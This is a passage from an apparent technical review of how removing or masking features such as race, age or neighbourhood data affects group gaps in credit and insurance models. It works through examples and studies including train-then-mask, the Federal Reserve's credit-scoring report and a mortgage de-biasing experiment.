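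A model trained on a small sample can also use a feature that has no real connection to the outcome. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that methods which alter a fixed model's inputs will give such a feature credit, and argues that only a full refit is guaranteed not to. This is a good reason to retrain when studying what predicts repayment, but a weaker one in an audit, because a weight the algorithm learned by accident still changes real applicants' scores.

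Flexible models can also behave unpredictably on the unrealistic combinations of feature values that some removal rules create. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) on 200 simulated records. The outcome depended on one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.9 with it. Where there were data, the forests' predictions roughly followed the first feature alone. In the regions without data, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both, because each tree based its prediction on records from one nearby region or another. Shuffling the irrelevant feature moves many records into these empty regions, so the feature looks important. Deleting it and retraining should barely reduce accuracy.

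In a larger simulation with ten features and 2,000 records, Hooker and Mentch found that shuffling made two correlated features look more important than three others with the same true weight, in both random forests and neural networks. Linear models ranked them correctly. More data helped, but when the correlation was high, the ranking was still wrong even with 5,000 records.

More data doesn't help if the training records and the applicants are different populations. *A Rank Graduation metric* notes that lenders often train on accepted applicants only, because nobody knows whether the rejected ones would have repaid. Suppose our lender's records cover only people who scored at least −0.6. Someone with an income of −1 needed a neighbourhood index of at least −0.2 to be accepted, so the accepted people with that income have an average index of about +0.1, compared with −0.8 among all applicants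 with that income. A flexible model retrained on the accepted borrowers would give this income a score of about −0.44, while conditional averaging over all applicants gives −0.9. The auditor should either average over the training population or expect this difference.

**Interactions**, where the effect of one feature depends on another, can make the two tests give different results even when the features are independent. Suppose the score is 0.5*X*, where *X* is income, plus another 0.5*X* for applicants whose neighbourhood index is above 1, and that income and neighbourhood are unrelated. Mean replacement sets everyone's index to 0, so nobody gets the second term and the score is 0.5*X*. But about 16 percent of people at every income have an index above 1, so the best model without the index is 0.5*X* + 0.16 × 0.5*X* = 0.58*X*. Randomly permuting the index would also give 0.58*X* on average,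 because it doesn't change the share of people above 1.

An interaction can also make a substitute hard to find. In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the outcome is *Z* × *W* plus noise, where *Z* and *W* are independent, and a third feature, *Q*, is a proxy for *Z*. None of the three predicts the outcome alone. If the correlation between *Q* and *Z* is 0.8, replacing *Z* with its mean of zero gives everybody a score of zero, while the best retrained model is 0.8 × *Q* × *W*. The original model didn't use *Q*, and an auditor who looked for substitutes by checking which features correlate with the outcome would have missed it.

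Because decisions depend on a threshold, two methods can give the same average score but lead to different decisions. Retraining and conditional averaging both give the applicant with an income of −1 an average score of −0.9. At the earlier cutoff of −0.6, the retrained model always rejects this applicant, while conditional averaging leads to approval in 16 percent of draws.

The cutoff can also create or remove a disagreement between the tests. The table shows the difference between the groups' approval rates, in percentage points, when *dₓ* = 1 and *dₚ* = 0.5, assuming groups of equal size with a normal distribution in each.

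| The lender approves | Original model | *P* replaced by its mean | Retrained without *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores of at least 0.5 | 28.5 | 24.0 | 36.3 |
| the top half of applicants | 33.3 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

With a fixed cutoff, the tests give opposite results on whether *P* widens or narrows the difference, as they did for the score gap. If the lender always approves the top half, the results are identical, and both show that *P* narrows the difference. The scores 0.5*X* and 0.9*X* rank applicants in the same order, so the lender approves the same people with either one.

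Mean replacement makes scores less spread out, which explains the first row. The standard deviation falls from 0.95 to 0.5, so fewer people reach the cutoff and the overall approval rate drops from 30 percent to 16. Much of group B's apparent improvement in the fixed-model test comes from this compression. If features other than income remained, the two models could rank people differently. Holding the approval rate fixed would then remove the part of the disagreement that comes only from the scale of the scores, but not all of it.

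### Explaining a discrepancy

Suppose an auditor has run both tests, using mean replacement for the fixed model, and the results disagree. The disagreement can be split into two parts:

retrained gap − mean-replaced gap = (conditional gap − mean-replaced gap) + (retrained gap − conditional gap)

The first part comes from the removal rule and the second from everything else. To measure them:

1. Check that both tests used the same people, the same outcome measure and the same threshold rule.
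2. Rerun the fixed-model test with conditional averaging. The simplest way is usually to train a second model to reproduce the original's scores without *P*.
3. Attribute the movement between the two fixed-model results to the removal rule.
4. Look for imperfect fit in the remainder. On held-out people with known outcomes, test whether the remaining features predict the errors of the original model or of the retrained one.
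5. Compare what is left with the variation between training runs.

The ridge regression lender makes a good test, because the right answer is known. With *dₓ* = *dₚ* = 1, the results are:

| Model | Group gap | Effect of *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | |
| *P* replaced by its mean | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| *P* replaced by conditional averaging | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Retrained without *P* | 0.75 | 0.15 |

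The gaps from the two original tests differ by 0.30. Changing the removal rule moves the fixed-model result by 0.36, more than the whole discrepancy, and leaves a remainder of −0.06. The errors explain that remainder. The penalty makes the original model's score too close to zero by an average of 0.09 for each unit of income and the retrained model's by 0.15, a difference of 0.06.

The 0.36 is the part of the neighbourhood's contribution that income can replace, not an error in either test, and the auditor should report it that way. The remainder is harder to interpret because, with a single retrained model, it could also be training noise.

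The second model in step 2 can fit badly, and its error would then appear in both parts with opposite signs, so the model should be flexible enough to capture how *P* depends on the other features. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) shows that, when the outcome is accuracy, a related method can identify a feature that adds nothing to the others if either the predictive model or the estimate of how *P* depends on the other features is accurate. That guarantee doesn't extend to the size of a group gap.

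If a remainder is too large to be noise and neither model's errors follow a pattern, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the set-up. The conditional averages may come from a different population than the training data, or a column calculated from *P* may still be in the retrained model.

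## Removing the protected attribute before or after training

Removing a feature can also be a remedy for discrimination, and the feature is then usually the protected attribute. A lender that wants a model that doesn't use race can delete the column for race, *T*, before training. It could instead train the model with *T* and then *mask* it by entering the same value of *T* for everyone. With either method, two applicants with the same other features get the same score. But the two methods can give the same applicant different scores, for the same reason that the two tests differ.

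Suppose a bank wants to automate the ratings that its loan officers give to applicants. *X* is an applicant's financial strength, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. *T* is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and the groups are the same size. Group A's average *X* is 1 higher than group B's. The officers' past ratings follow

rating = 0.5*X* + 0.4*T* + noise,

so they rate a member of group A 0.4 higher than an equally strong member of group B.

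A model trained on all the features learns these weights, and its group gap is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 = 0.9. Masking *T* in this model reduces the gap to 0.5. If the bank instead deletes *T* before training, the model uses *X* as a proxy for it. The covariance of *T* and *X* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 (the two groups' shares times their difference in *X*). Since *X* has a variance of 1, the slope of *T* on *X* is 0.25. The weight on *X* therefore rises to 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6, which makes the gap 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

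| Model | Score | Group gap | Effect of *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with *T* | 0.5*X* + 0.4*T* | 0.9 | |
| Trained with *T*, then masked at its average | 0.5*X* + 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Trained without *T* | 0.6*X* + 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is omitted-variable bias again. The officers gave *X* a weight of 0.5, but the model trained without group gives it 0.6, because strong applicants are more likely to belong to group A, which the officers favoured. A quarter of the officers' preference for group A therefore remains in the model, even though its training data didn't include group.

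### Averaging over the protected attribute

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to avoid this. The modeller first trains a model *m* on all the features, including *T*. The score for a person with other features *x′* is then the average of the model's predictions for each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population:

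score(*x′*) = Σ Pr[*T* = *t*] × *m*(*x′*, *t*).

For the bank, this is 0.5 × (0.5*X*) + 0.5 × (0.5*X* + 0.4) = 0.5*X* + 0.2, the masked model in the table. Randomly permuting *T* in a fixed model gives the same result on average, so the method amounts to running the fixed-model test on the protected attribute and keeping the altered model.

Pope and Sydnor had in mind contentious variables such as ZIP codes and credit scores. Banning these would stop them from acting as proxies for race, but would also lose the predictive information they carry apart from race. Training with *T* separates the two contributions. Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which predicts which Americans will exhaust their unemployment benefits and sends them to job services early. They report that averaging can eliminate proxy effects while keeping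 predictive accuracy that a ban would lose.

### How a learning algorithm can start redlining

With only one other feature, masking and deleting leave applicants in the same order. With several, the order can change.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give an example based on redlining, the practice of refusing or restricting loans in neighbourhoods because of who lives there. Loan officers set an interest rate of

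rate = β₀ − *x*₁ − *t*,

where β₀ is a base rate, *x*₁ is the applicant's relative salary and *t* is positive for white applicants and negative for others. The data also record *x*₂, the wealth of the neighbourhood, which the officers ignored. Salary is unrelated to race, but neighbourhood wealth has a correlation of *r* with it. If the bank deletes race and trains a linear model, it gets

rate = β₀ − *x*₁ − *r* × *x*₂.

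The model now charges people more for living in poor neighbourhoods, which no officer did.

For example, suppose *t* is +1 or −1 in equal shares, *x*₂ has a variance of 1 and *r* is 0.5. The officers charged non-white applicants 2 points more. Under a masked model, both groups get the same rate on average, while under the model trained without race, non-white applicants get a rate 0.5 points higher. Training without race also changes the relative rates of applicants of the same race. Suppose one non-white applicant has a salary of 0.3 and lives in a poor neighbourhood (*x*₂ = −1), and another has a salary of 0 and lives in a wealthy neighbourhood (*x*₂ = +1). The officers gave the first applicant a rate 0.3 points lower than the second, but under the model trained without race, the first applicant's rate is 0.7 points higher.

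Grabowicz and colleagues call this *induced discrimination*, which they define as a change in the influence of a feature associated with the protected attribute, compared with a process that didn't discriminate through that feature. Their main remedy, the "marginal interventional mixture", is the same average over groups that Pope and Sydnor use. They show that it preserves the joint influence of the other features under two measures of influence.

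In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi use the reversed order itself as the sign that something has gone wrong. Let *h*\* be the most accurate model that uses every feature, including *T*. Another model *h* shows no *latent discrimination* if, for any two people *i* and *j* in the same group,

- *h*\*(*i*) > *h*\*(*j*) implies *h*(*i*) ≥ *h*(*j*), and
- *h*\*(*i*) = *h*\*(*j*) implies *h*(*i*) = *h*(*j*).

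Two people in the same group have the same *T*, so ignoring *T* is no reason for a model to change their order. If the order does change, the model is probably using their other features as a proxy for their group. The two applicants above fail this condition. The first bank's model passes, even though deleting *T* left it with a gap of 0.6 between the groups instead of 0.5, because the definition concerns only the order within each group.

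Their method, *train-then-mask*, has these steps:

1. Train the most accurate model on all the features, including *T*.
2. Set *T* to the same value for everyone, such as 0.
3. Add a constant, τ, to every score, choosing the value that makes the decisions most accurate on a separate set of records.

The constant offsets the arbitrary choice in step 2. Setting everyone's *T* to 1 instead of 0 would raise every score at the first bank by 0.4, and a different τ would cancel the increase.

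The method's guarantee depends on the model being *separable*, meaning that it can be written as

*h*\*(*t*, *x′*) = *g*(*t*, *K*(*x′*)),

where *K* boils all the other features down to a single number. If *g* always rises with *K*, people in the same group rank by *K* alone, whichever group it is, so masking can't reorder them. Ghili and colleagues prove that the masked model with the best τ is then the most accurate model that neither uses *T* nor shows latent discrimination. Linear and logistic regression are separable, but neural networks generally aren't.

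Neither definition requires the groups to have similar results, and masking can widen a gap between them. Ghili and colleagues give an example in which a college admits three of four protected applicants and two of four others, but discriminates by rejecting a protected applicant whose test score and activities are identical to those of an unprotected applicant it admits. Equalising admission rates would take places away from the protected group, whereas masking would extend its lead.

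### Results on standard data

Ghili and colleagues compared the methods on three data sets, using a linear classifier called a support vector machine and averaging the results of ten experiments. The gap here is the difference, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of positive predictions, and accuracy is in brackets.

| Data and protected attribute | Trained with *T* | Trained without *T* | Trained with *T*, then masked |
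|---|---|---|---|
| US census income, sex | 17.0 (82.5%) | 16.3 (82.4%) | 9.2 (82.3%) |
| German credit, age | 26 (75%) | 23 (73%) | 19 (74%) |
| COMPAS, race | 35 (76.8%) | 22 (76.5%) | 20 (76.6%) |

In the census data, deleting sex before training narrowed the gap by less than a point, while masking it after training narrowed the gap by almost eight points. In COMPAS, most of the improvement came from not using race, and whether the researchers removed it before or after training made little difference.

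Part of the census result comes from the threshold. The masked model predicted a high income for 18.8 percent of men, down from 24.8, and 9.6 percent of women, up from 7.8. It made fewer positive predictions overall, which tends to shrink a gap measured in percentage points. But the women's rate also rose from 31 to 51 percent of the men's rate, which a stricter threshold wouldn't normally cause.

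The models trained without *T* reversed only 0.5 to 1.6 percent of same-group pairs, and the masked models reversed none, as the theory requires. With neural networks, which aren't separable, masking reversed 6 to 26 percent of pairs, though deleting *T* reversed more in all three data sets.

Grabowicz and colleagues ran similar tests with logistic regression. In simulated data, a feature's weight grew with its correlation to the protected attribute when they deleted the attribute, but stayed level when they used averaging. On COMPAS, German credit and census data, averaging kept the influence of the two features most correlated with the attribute close to its level in the full model. Most of the rival methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but these methods were less accurate and either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one of the correlated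 features.

Accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide here, because the test data contain the same prejudice as the training data. At the first bank, the masked model's average squared error against the officers' ratings is 0.04 above the minimum, while that of the model trained without *T* is only 0.03 above it. The model trained without *T* therefore looks better on the only data the bank has, although it is more prejudiced. If the bank could compare the models with the ratings the officers would have given without their preference, 0.5*X* plus a constant, the masked model would have no error beyond that constant, while the model trained without *T* would have 0.01.

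Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, therefore judge methods by *cross-loss*, a model's error on fair outcomes after training on possibly unfair ones. They also refine the averaging by choosing the group weights that best fit the training data, instead of using each group's share of the population. They prove that this method recovers the fair scores up to a constant if the prejudice only adds an amount that depends on *T*, as at the bank, and the model can represent the process that produced the data.

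Testing this on real data requires knowing the fair outcomes, so the researchers used photographs of celebrities labelled as blond or not blond. They relabelled half of the blond men in the training set as not blond. A neural network trained on these labels did badly on blond men, apparently because it used features such as face shape as proxies for gender. They then trained another network on the same photographs, with coloured boxes added in the corners to show the person's gender. To classify a new photograph, they ran the network on it once with each colour of box and averaged the two predictions. The errors and disparities fell almost to the level of a network trained on the correct labels.

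Wider boxes helped more, up to about 10 pixels. It seems that *T* must not only be in the data but also be easier for the algorithm to use than the proxies.

On the COMPAS and German credit datasets, the refined method performed about as well as deleting the protected attribute. Nobody knows the fair outcomes in those data, so this result could mean either that proxying is minor there or that the available measures can't detect it.

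### Adding bias to real mortgage decisions

*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev 2024) applies the same idea to lending. It uses data on 2,067,993 mortgage applications from 2018, of which lenders denied 6.5 percent. Hispanic or Latino applicants made up 7.2 percent of the sample. Tenev randomly switched some of their approvals to denials until the group's denial rate had roughly doubled. Tenev then trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the altered decisions and tested which methods could recover the original ones.

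Two of the remedies are new here. One trains the model with ethnicity as a feature, predicts each applicant's chance of approval as if they belonged to each group, and keeps the higher prediction. The other, FairXGBoost, penalises the model during training if its predictions are associated with ethnicity. Tenev set each model's cutoff so that the model would deny about 7.2 percent of applicants, the rate in the altered data.

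| | Hispanic or Latino denied | Others denied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | 3.3 |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% | 13.1 |
| Trained without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% | 10.9 |
| Averaged over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% | 6.8 |
| More favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 6.9 |
| FairXGBoost | 10.9% | 6.9% | 4.0 |

Deleting ethnicity before training removed only about a fifth of the added difference. The bias was random within the group, so no feature except ethnicity could explain it, but the algorithm still reproduced most of the difference from other features such as location, income and property type.

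Averaging removed almost two-thirds of the disparity. The rest is not all due to prejudice, because every model had to deny more people than the real lenders did, and a single cutoff can exaggerate differences in average risk.

FairXGBoost came closest to the original difference, but it was worse at separating approved applications from denied ones. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen application that lenders had approved above one they had denied was 0.704, compared with 0.784 or 0.785 for the other three methods. It also denied more non-Hispanic applicants whom the lenders had approved than any other method did. Tenev gives no confidence intervals, so the other three methods, which are nearly tied, can't be ranked, but the denial rates of 17.3 and 13.5 percent are far enough apart to take seriously in a sample this large.

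In a second experiment, Tenev switched approvals to denials in the census tracts with the largest Hispanic populations, instead of targeting Hispanic applicants. Taking the more favourable prediction now left two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants in place. Everyone in those tracts had been denied, so the model had no favoured group there to learn from.

Averaging did much better, but the comparison was uneven. Tenev averaged over the applicant's county as well as ethnicity, which the other methods didn't do. Averaging over ethnicity alone would probably have done poorly too, since ethnicity made no difference to an applicant's treatment within a tract. To average over location, the bank must first suspect that the prejudice operated through it, and it then loses whatever location legitimately predicts.

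### Models that never receive the attribute

After masking, the first bank uses the score 0.5*X* + 0.2, which has no input for *T*, so an auditor who runs the fixed-model test on *T* will find an effect of zero. But the bank's access to *T* during training changed the model. If the bank ran its whole procedure on data without *T*, the weight on *X* would be 0.6 and the gap 0.6. The algorithm-level effect of *T* is therefore 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so access to the protected attribute narrowed the gap.

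Access to *T* in training can also have effects that are harder to defend. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) study what they call *disparate learning processes*, which use the protected attribute in training to equalise groups' results but produce a model that doesn't take it as input.

In their main example, an employer has hired purely on work experience. Of 2,000 simulated applicants, the women average about 5 years of experience and the men 11, so the employer hired many more men. The data also include hair length, which did not affect hiring but tends to be greater for women. They trained a model under a constraint that pushed it towards equal hiring rates for men and women, and it nearly achieved them by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom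 the employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected.

Removing gender from the fixed model again shows no effect. Testing the whole procedure by retraining without gender would show a large effect, because the algorithm couldn't apply the constraint and would gain nothing from using hair length. An auditor who happened to suspect hair length could also find the problem by removing that feature from the fixed model.

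Lipton and colleagues then tried this on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than guessing. The constrained method turned 43 admissions in the test data into rejections, including those of 5 women, the group it was supposed to help. These five women had features more typical of male applicants.

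If the other features completely determine *T*, so that *T* = *g*(*X′*), a model doesn't need *T* as an input, because any rule *f*(*X′*, *T*) is the same as *f*(*X′*, *g*(*X′*)). *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) reports strong evidence that something like this happens in practice. Neural networks trained to give groups equal rates of positive decisions separated people by protected attribute in their last layer, although they never received the attribute when making predictions.

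Lipton and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker who wants equal approval rates across groups should use the protected attribute *T* openly, with a separate cutoff for each group. This preserves the ranking within each group and is at least as accurate as any group-blind rule with the same approval rates. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the best rule for a decision-maker who may use the attribute only in training, but that rule can't be more accurate than separate cutoffs.

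The hair-length problem is a much weaker objection to masking. A masked model isn't trained to equalise anything, so a feature that only reveals gender doesn't help it. If the model is separable, it also keeps the order within each group, unlike the constrained model in the hiring example.

### Objections to masking

To train with *T*, a lender has to know it. US law requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race and ethnicity, but lenders may have no such records for other kinds of credit. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) include mandatory collection of this information among their proposals for combating proxy discrimination, along with models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable variables. (Whether a lender may lawfully train on the attribute is a separate question.)

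Imperfect group records still help. If the first bank has the wrong group for a random tenth of its applicants, the weight on *X* is about 0.54, so masking leaves a gap of about 0.54 instead of 0.50. That is closer to the ideal than the 0.60 the bank gets without any records. Real estimates of group membership, such as guesses from names and addresses, contain errors that aren't random, so the benefit could be smaller.

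Another objection is that masked scores aren't *calibrated*, meaning they don't match average outcomes. Ghili and colleagues concede this for their own method and for every other method that tries to prevent proxying. At the bank, applicants with *X* = 1 get a masked score of 0.7, but their past ratings average about 0.8 because most of them belong to group A. If the extra 0.4 for group A is the officers' prejudice, masking is meant to produce this mismatch.

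But suppose the outcome is actual repayment, and members of group A repay more reliably for a reason missing from the records. The masked model would then underestimate group A and overestimate group B at every level of *X*. Some borrowers in group B would get loans they can't repay, which Tenev warns may be worse for them than a denial. The case for masking is therefore much stronger for models of past human decisions than for models of repayment, unless the lender has reason to think the repayment records are distorted. The weight on *T* looks the same in both situations, so the lender can't tell from the data alone which one it is in.

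Interactions with *T* cause a more technical problem. Suppose the officers also gave more credit for financial strength in group A:

rating = 0.5*X* + 0.4*T* + 0.3*X* × *T* + noise.

The weight on *X* in the masked model now depends on the value that the bank enters for *T*.

| Method | Weight on *X* | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone entered as group B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone entered as group A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
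| Averaged over the two groups | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Linear model trained without *T* | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the bank enters everyone as group A, the gap is larger than if it had never used *T*. In their refined method, Grabowicz and colleagues choose the weights by how well they fit the training data. Here that would put 74 percent of the weight on group A and leave a gap of 0.72, almost as large as after deleting *T*. Their proof doesn't cover this case, because the prejudice isn't a simple addition. With several features, an interaction can also make the two groups' rankings conflict, so that no single ranking satisfies both.

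Such interactions occur in mortgage data. Hispanic or Latino applicants have a higher denial rate overall, but among applicants whose debt payments exceed 80 percent of their income, lenders denied 75 percent of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80 percent of everyone else. Averaging by population share doesn't treat the groups evenly here either, because with a minority of 7.2 percent, the result is close to a model of the majority. Tenev addresses this by taking the more favourable prediction. In a model trained on the original decisions, this gave 18 percent of Hispanic or Latino applicants the prediction for their own group. A bank that averages or masks can at least try several values of *T* and check whether its decisions change.

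Masking also doesn't remove prejudice that affects the ratings through other variables. The bank's remaining gap of 0.5 comes entirely from *X*, which may itself reflect discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues consider a salary that equals skill plus a premium for race. Removing race from the loan model doesn't remove that premium, so they propose applying the method twice, first to a model of salary and then to the loan model with the corrected salary. This requires a judgement that the premium is unfair, and either data on skill or an employer willing to supply a corrected salary.

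Train-then-mask has the same weakness because its definition of latent discrimination treats the full model's ranking within each group as correct. If the officers marked down everyone from certain neighbourhoods because of who lived there, the full model learns to do the same. Masking race preserves that ranking, so the bank has to examine the neighbourhood feature itself.

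## Testing suspected proxies in credit and insurance

Most of the features that auditors suspect are possible proxies for protected attributes, rather than the attributes themselves. The length of a person's credit history, for instance, helps predict repayment but also correlates with age. In 2003 the US Congress ordered two agencies to find out whether such features disadvantaged particular groups. The Federal Reserve Board studied credit scores, and the Federal Trade Commission studied the scores that insurers calculate from credit records.

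### A credit score built for testing

Commercial scoring models are secret, so the Federal Reserve Board's staff built their own for the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). They used the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, which the credit bureau TransUnion drew in June 2003 and updated in December 2004. They matched these to Social Security records of race, sex and date of birth, which nobody had done before for a national sample. The main analysis covers the 232,467 of them who had commercial credit scores.

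TransUnion supplied 312 features, such as the number of months since a person last fell behind on an account. The staff's procedure chose 19 of them and spread them across three formulas, known as scorecards. One scorecard was for people with very few accounts, one for people with a serious delinquency or something similar on their record, and one for everybody else, whose files were called "clean". The final score is a rank from 0 to 100, so a score of 50 is better than half the sample. Black people scored an average of 28.3 points lower than non-Hispanic white people.

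The Federal Reserve Board then ran a retraining test on each feature:

1. Delete the feature from one scorecard.
2. Re-estimate the weights on that scorecard's remaining features.
3. Convert the new scores to ranks again.
4. Compare each group's average score with its original average.

For most groups, dropping a single feature changed the average score by a point or less. The Board attributed this to the high correlation among the features, which let the remaining ones substitute for the one dropped. The staff didn't choose new features after each deletion, although nearly 300 unused ones were available, so a real lender might have seen even smaller changes.

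The main exception was the average age of a person's accounts. When the staff dropped it from the clean scorecard, people under 30 gained 5.4 points on average and recent immigrants gained 6.7.

The Board also divided the original model's gaps among its features without re-estimating anything. In a linear score, a feature's part of the gap is its weight times the difference between the two groups' averages, which is also what the fixed-model test gives under mean replacement. Because the Board's scores are ranks, the match is only approximate here. Still, the report contains something close to both tests for the same feature:

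| Gap | Part due to the age of accounts in the fixed model | Part that disappears after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants and people born in the US, clean scorecard | more than two-thirds | about half (14.6 points falls to 7.6) |
| People under 30 and people aged 62 or over, serious-delinquency scorecard | about one-fifth | about one-fifth |

In the first row, at least 9.7 points of the fixed model's gap come from the age of accounts, but retraining without that feature removes only 7.0 points. The remaining features seem to partly substitute for it in the retrained model. There is little sign of such substitution in the second row.

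The fixed-model and retrained results are harder to compare for race. On the serious-delinquency scorecard, three features account for more than 60 percent of the gap between Black and white people in the fixed model. Re-estimating that scorecard without any payment-history features raised Black people's average score by only about 2 points.

More than half of the 28.3-point racial gap arises because Black people are more likely to be on the two scorecards with lower average scores. None of these deletions changed who was on which scorecard, because the staff kept the original assignments and re-estimated each scorecard separately. The retraining test therefore can't show how large the gap would be if the lender had used a single formula for everyone or had assigned people to scorecards differently.

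### Weights estimated without race or age

The Board also wanted to know whether any feature got its weight by acting as a proxy for race or age. Dropping a feature doesn't show this, so the staff kept all 19 features and re-estimated their weights in what they called race-neutral and age-neutral settings.

They did this in two ways. First, they trained the model only on non-Hispanic white people, so no feature could improve predictions by revealing race. But the resulting weights describe only white borrowers and come from fewer people. Second, they trained on everyone with race as an extra input, then left race out when calculating scores. This is the train-then-mask method under another name. It uses all the data, but it assumes that race shifts the scores of everyone in a group by the same amount.

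Both gave nearly the same result. Black people's average score rose by 0.1 points, and only about 2 percent of all individuals moved by 5 points or more. The model also separated good borrowers from bad ones just as well as before.

For age, the staff trained one model on people aged 40 or over, with adjustments for each year of age, and another on everybody, with similar adjustments. This time the scores changed, and in the model trained on everybody, people under 30 lost 0.4 points, people aged 62 or over gained 1.5, and recent immigrants lost about 0.7.

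The main cause was again the age of accounts, which received *more* weight in the age-neutral models, where one would expect a proxy for age to receive less. By the formula for omitted variables, leaving age out changes the feature's weight by the slope of age on the feature times the effect of age itself. The slope is positive because older people have older accounts, so leaving age out can lower the weight only if older people repay slightly less reliably than younger people with the same credit record. (The Board's model isn't exactly linear, so this is a rough guide.) Without age in the data, the weight on account age combined the good sign of an old account with the slightly bad sign of an old borrower.

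Two retraining tests of the same feature therefore give opposite results. Access to the age of accounts widened the gap between young and old on the clean scorecard by about 7 points, or a quarter, while the feature's role as a proxy for age narrowed the overall gap by about 2 points. The results are compatible because most of the feature's effect has nothing to do with proxying. The proxying had already made older people's scores too low, and an auditor who deleted the feature to stop it from acting as a proxy for age would lower them further relative to those of the young.

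On the clean scorecard, deleting the feature would also move 46 percent of people's scores by at least a point in the wrong direction, judged by their later repayment, and only 30 percent in the right direction. The Board preferred to keep the feature and give it the weight from the age-neutral model. That nearly eliminated the unearned advantage of young people and recent immigrants, and removed about half of the disadvantage of people aged 62 or over.

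### Repeating the feature selection

Economists at the Federal Reserve later reworked the study with the same data. They defined a feature as having disparate impact if it predicts repayment at least partly because it stands in for membership in a group. This definition is much narrower than the legal one, because a feature could produce the whole 28-point gap and still have no disparate impact by the economists' definition.

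They tried eight neutral settings, covering race, sex and age. Re-estimating the weights changed the average scores of racial groups and of men and women by less than 0.2 points. In the age-neutral settings, the young again lost points and the old gained them. The weight on the age of accounts increased substantially. Compared with the typical account age of someone under 30, that of someone over 62 roughly doubled the odds of good repayment in the ordinary model and multiplied them by about 2.6 in the age-neutral models.

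The economists also reran the whole procedure, including the choice of features. Unlike re-estimating the weights, this can reveal whether a useful feature was left out because its relationship with race or age hid its value. They found little of this. The race-neutral procedure picked two features that the original hadn't, but both were closely related to the features they replaced. For example, it replaced the share of available credit in use on credit cards and similar accounts with the share in use on all accounts. In every sex-neutral model, one scorecard included the number of applications for credit, which it hadn't in the original, but this made no real difference to any group's average score.

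They concluded that the age effect was too small to be worth correcting. Lenders rarely have the demographic data needed to estimate neutral weights, and banning the feature would make the scores much less accurate.

It is less certain that the findings hold for the scores lenders buy. To test a commercial model this way, the economists would have needed its list of features, how each one enters the model, the weights, and the original training data with everyone's race and sex added. They knew of no commercial model for which all this existed. They did have two commercial scores for each person, and their own model's group averages were generally within 2 points of the averages for those scores. This suggests that the gaps between groups are similar in size, but two models can produce the same gaps from different features.

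*Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used regression to test whether the racial make-up of people's ZIP codes predicted their VantageScores, a type of commercial credit score. The data covered about 500,000 people in North Carolina and didn't include anyone's race. The study used the racial make-up of both residents and mortgage applicants in each ZIP code, because people who apply for credit there may not resemble its residents. This method measures how a fixed model's scores relate to a neighbourhood's racial make-up, but it can't show what the developer's algorithm would have done without a given feature.

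### Comparing a feature's weight with and without the protected attribute

The Board's second race-neutral method is one version of a more general test. The auditor trains the model twice, once with the protected attribute and once without it, and compares the suspected feature's weight in the two models. If the weight is larger without the attribute, the difference is the part of that weight that comes from proxying. The Federal Trade Commission used this kind of comparison in its study of car insurance and concluded that insurance scores had little effect as a proxy for race or ethnicity.

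Suppose an insurer predicts yearly claims from a credit-based insurance score, *S*, standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Groups A and B are the same size, and group B's average score is 0.8 lower. *T* is 1 for members of group B and 0 for group A. In dollars, claims follow

claims = 500 − 80*S* + 60*T* + noise.

| Model | Predicted claims | Group B's average minus group A's |
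|---|---|---|
| Trained with *T* | 500 − 80*S* + 60*T* | $124.00 |
| Trained with *T*, then masked at its average | 530 − 80*S* | $64.00 |
| Trained without *T* | 530 − 92*S* | $73.60 |
| Trained without *T* or *S* | 530 | $0 |

The weight on the score is 92 without *T* and 80 with it, so 12 of the 92, or 13 percent, is there because the score stands in for group membership. This proxy effect adds $9.60 to the difference between the groups.

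Both ways of removing a feature give a much larger number. The whole $73.60 disappears whether the auditor deletes *S* and retrains or replaces *S* with its average in the fixed model. These tests measure everything the score contributes to the gap, including the part that reflects a real difference in claims between people with high and low scores. The weight comparison isolates the part that comes from the score's correlation with *T*. It requires training a second model, so it describes the learning algorithm and doesn't show how much the score added to a particular customer's premium.

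The effect of proxying on the gap has a simple formula in linear regression. It equals the weight on *T* times *R*², the share of the variation in *T* that the other features explain. Here *R*² is 0.16, and 60 × 0.16 = 9.6. (Training without *T* adds the weight on *T* times each person's predicted *T* to the score, and the difference between the groups' average predicted *T* is exactly *R*².)

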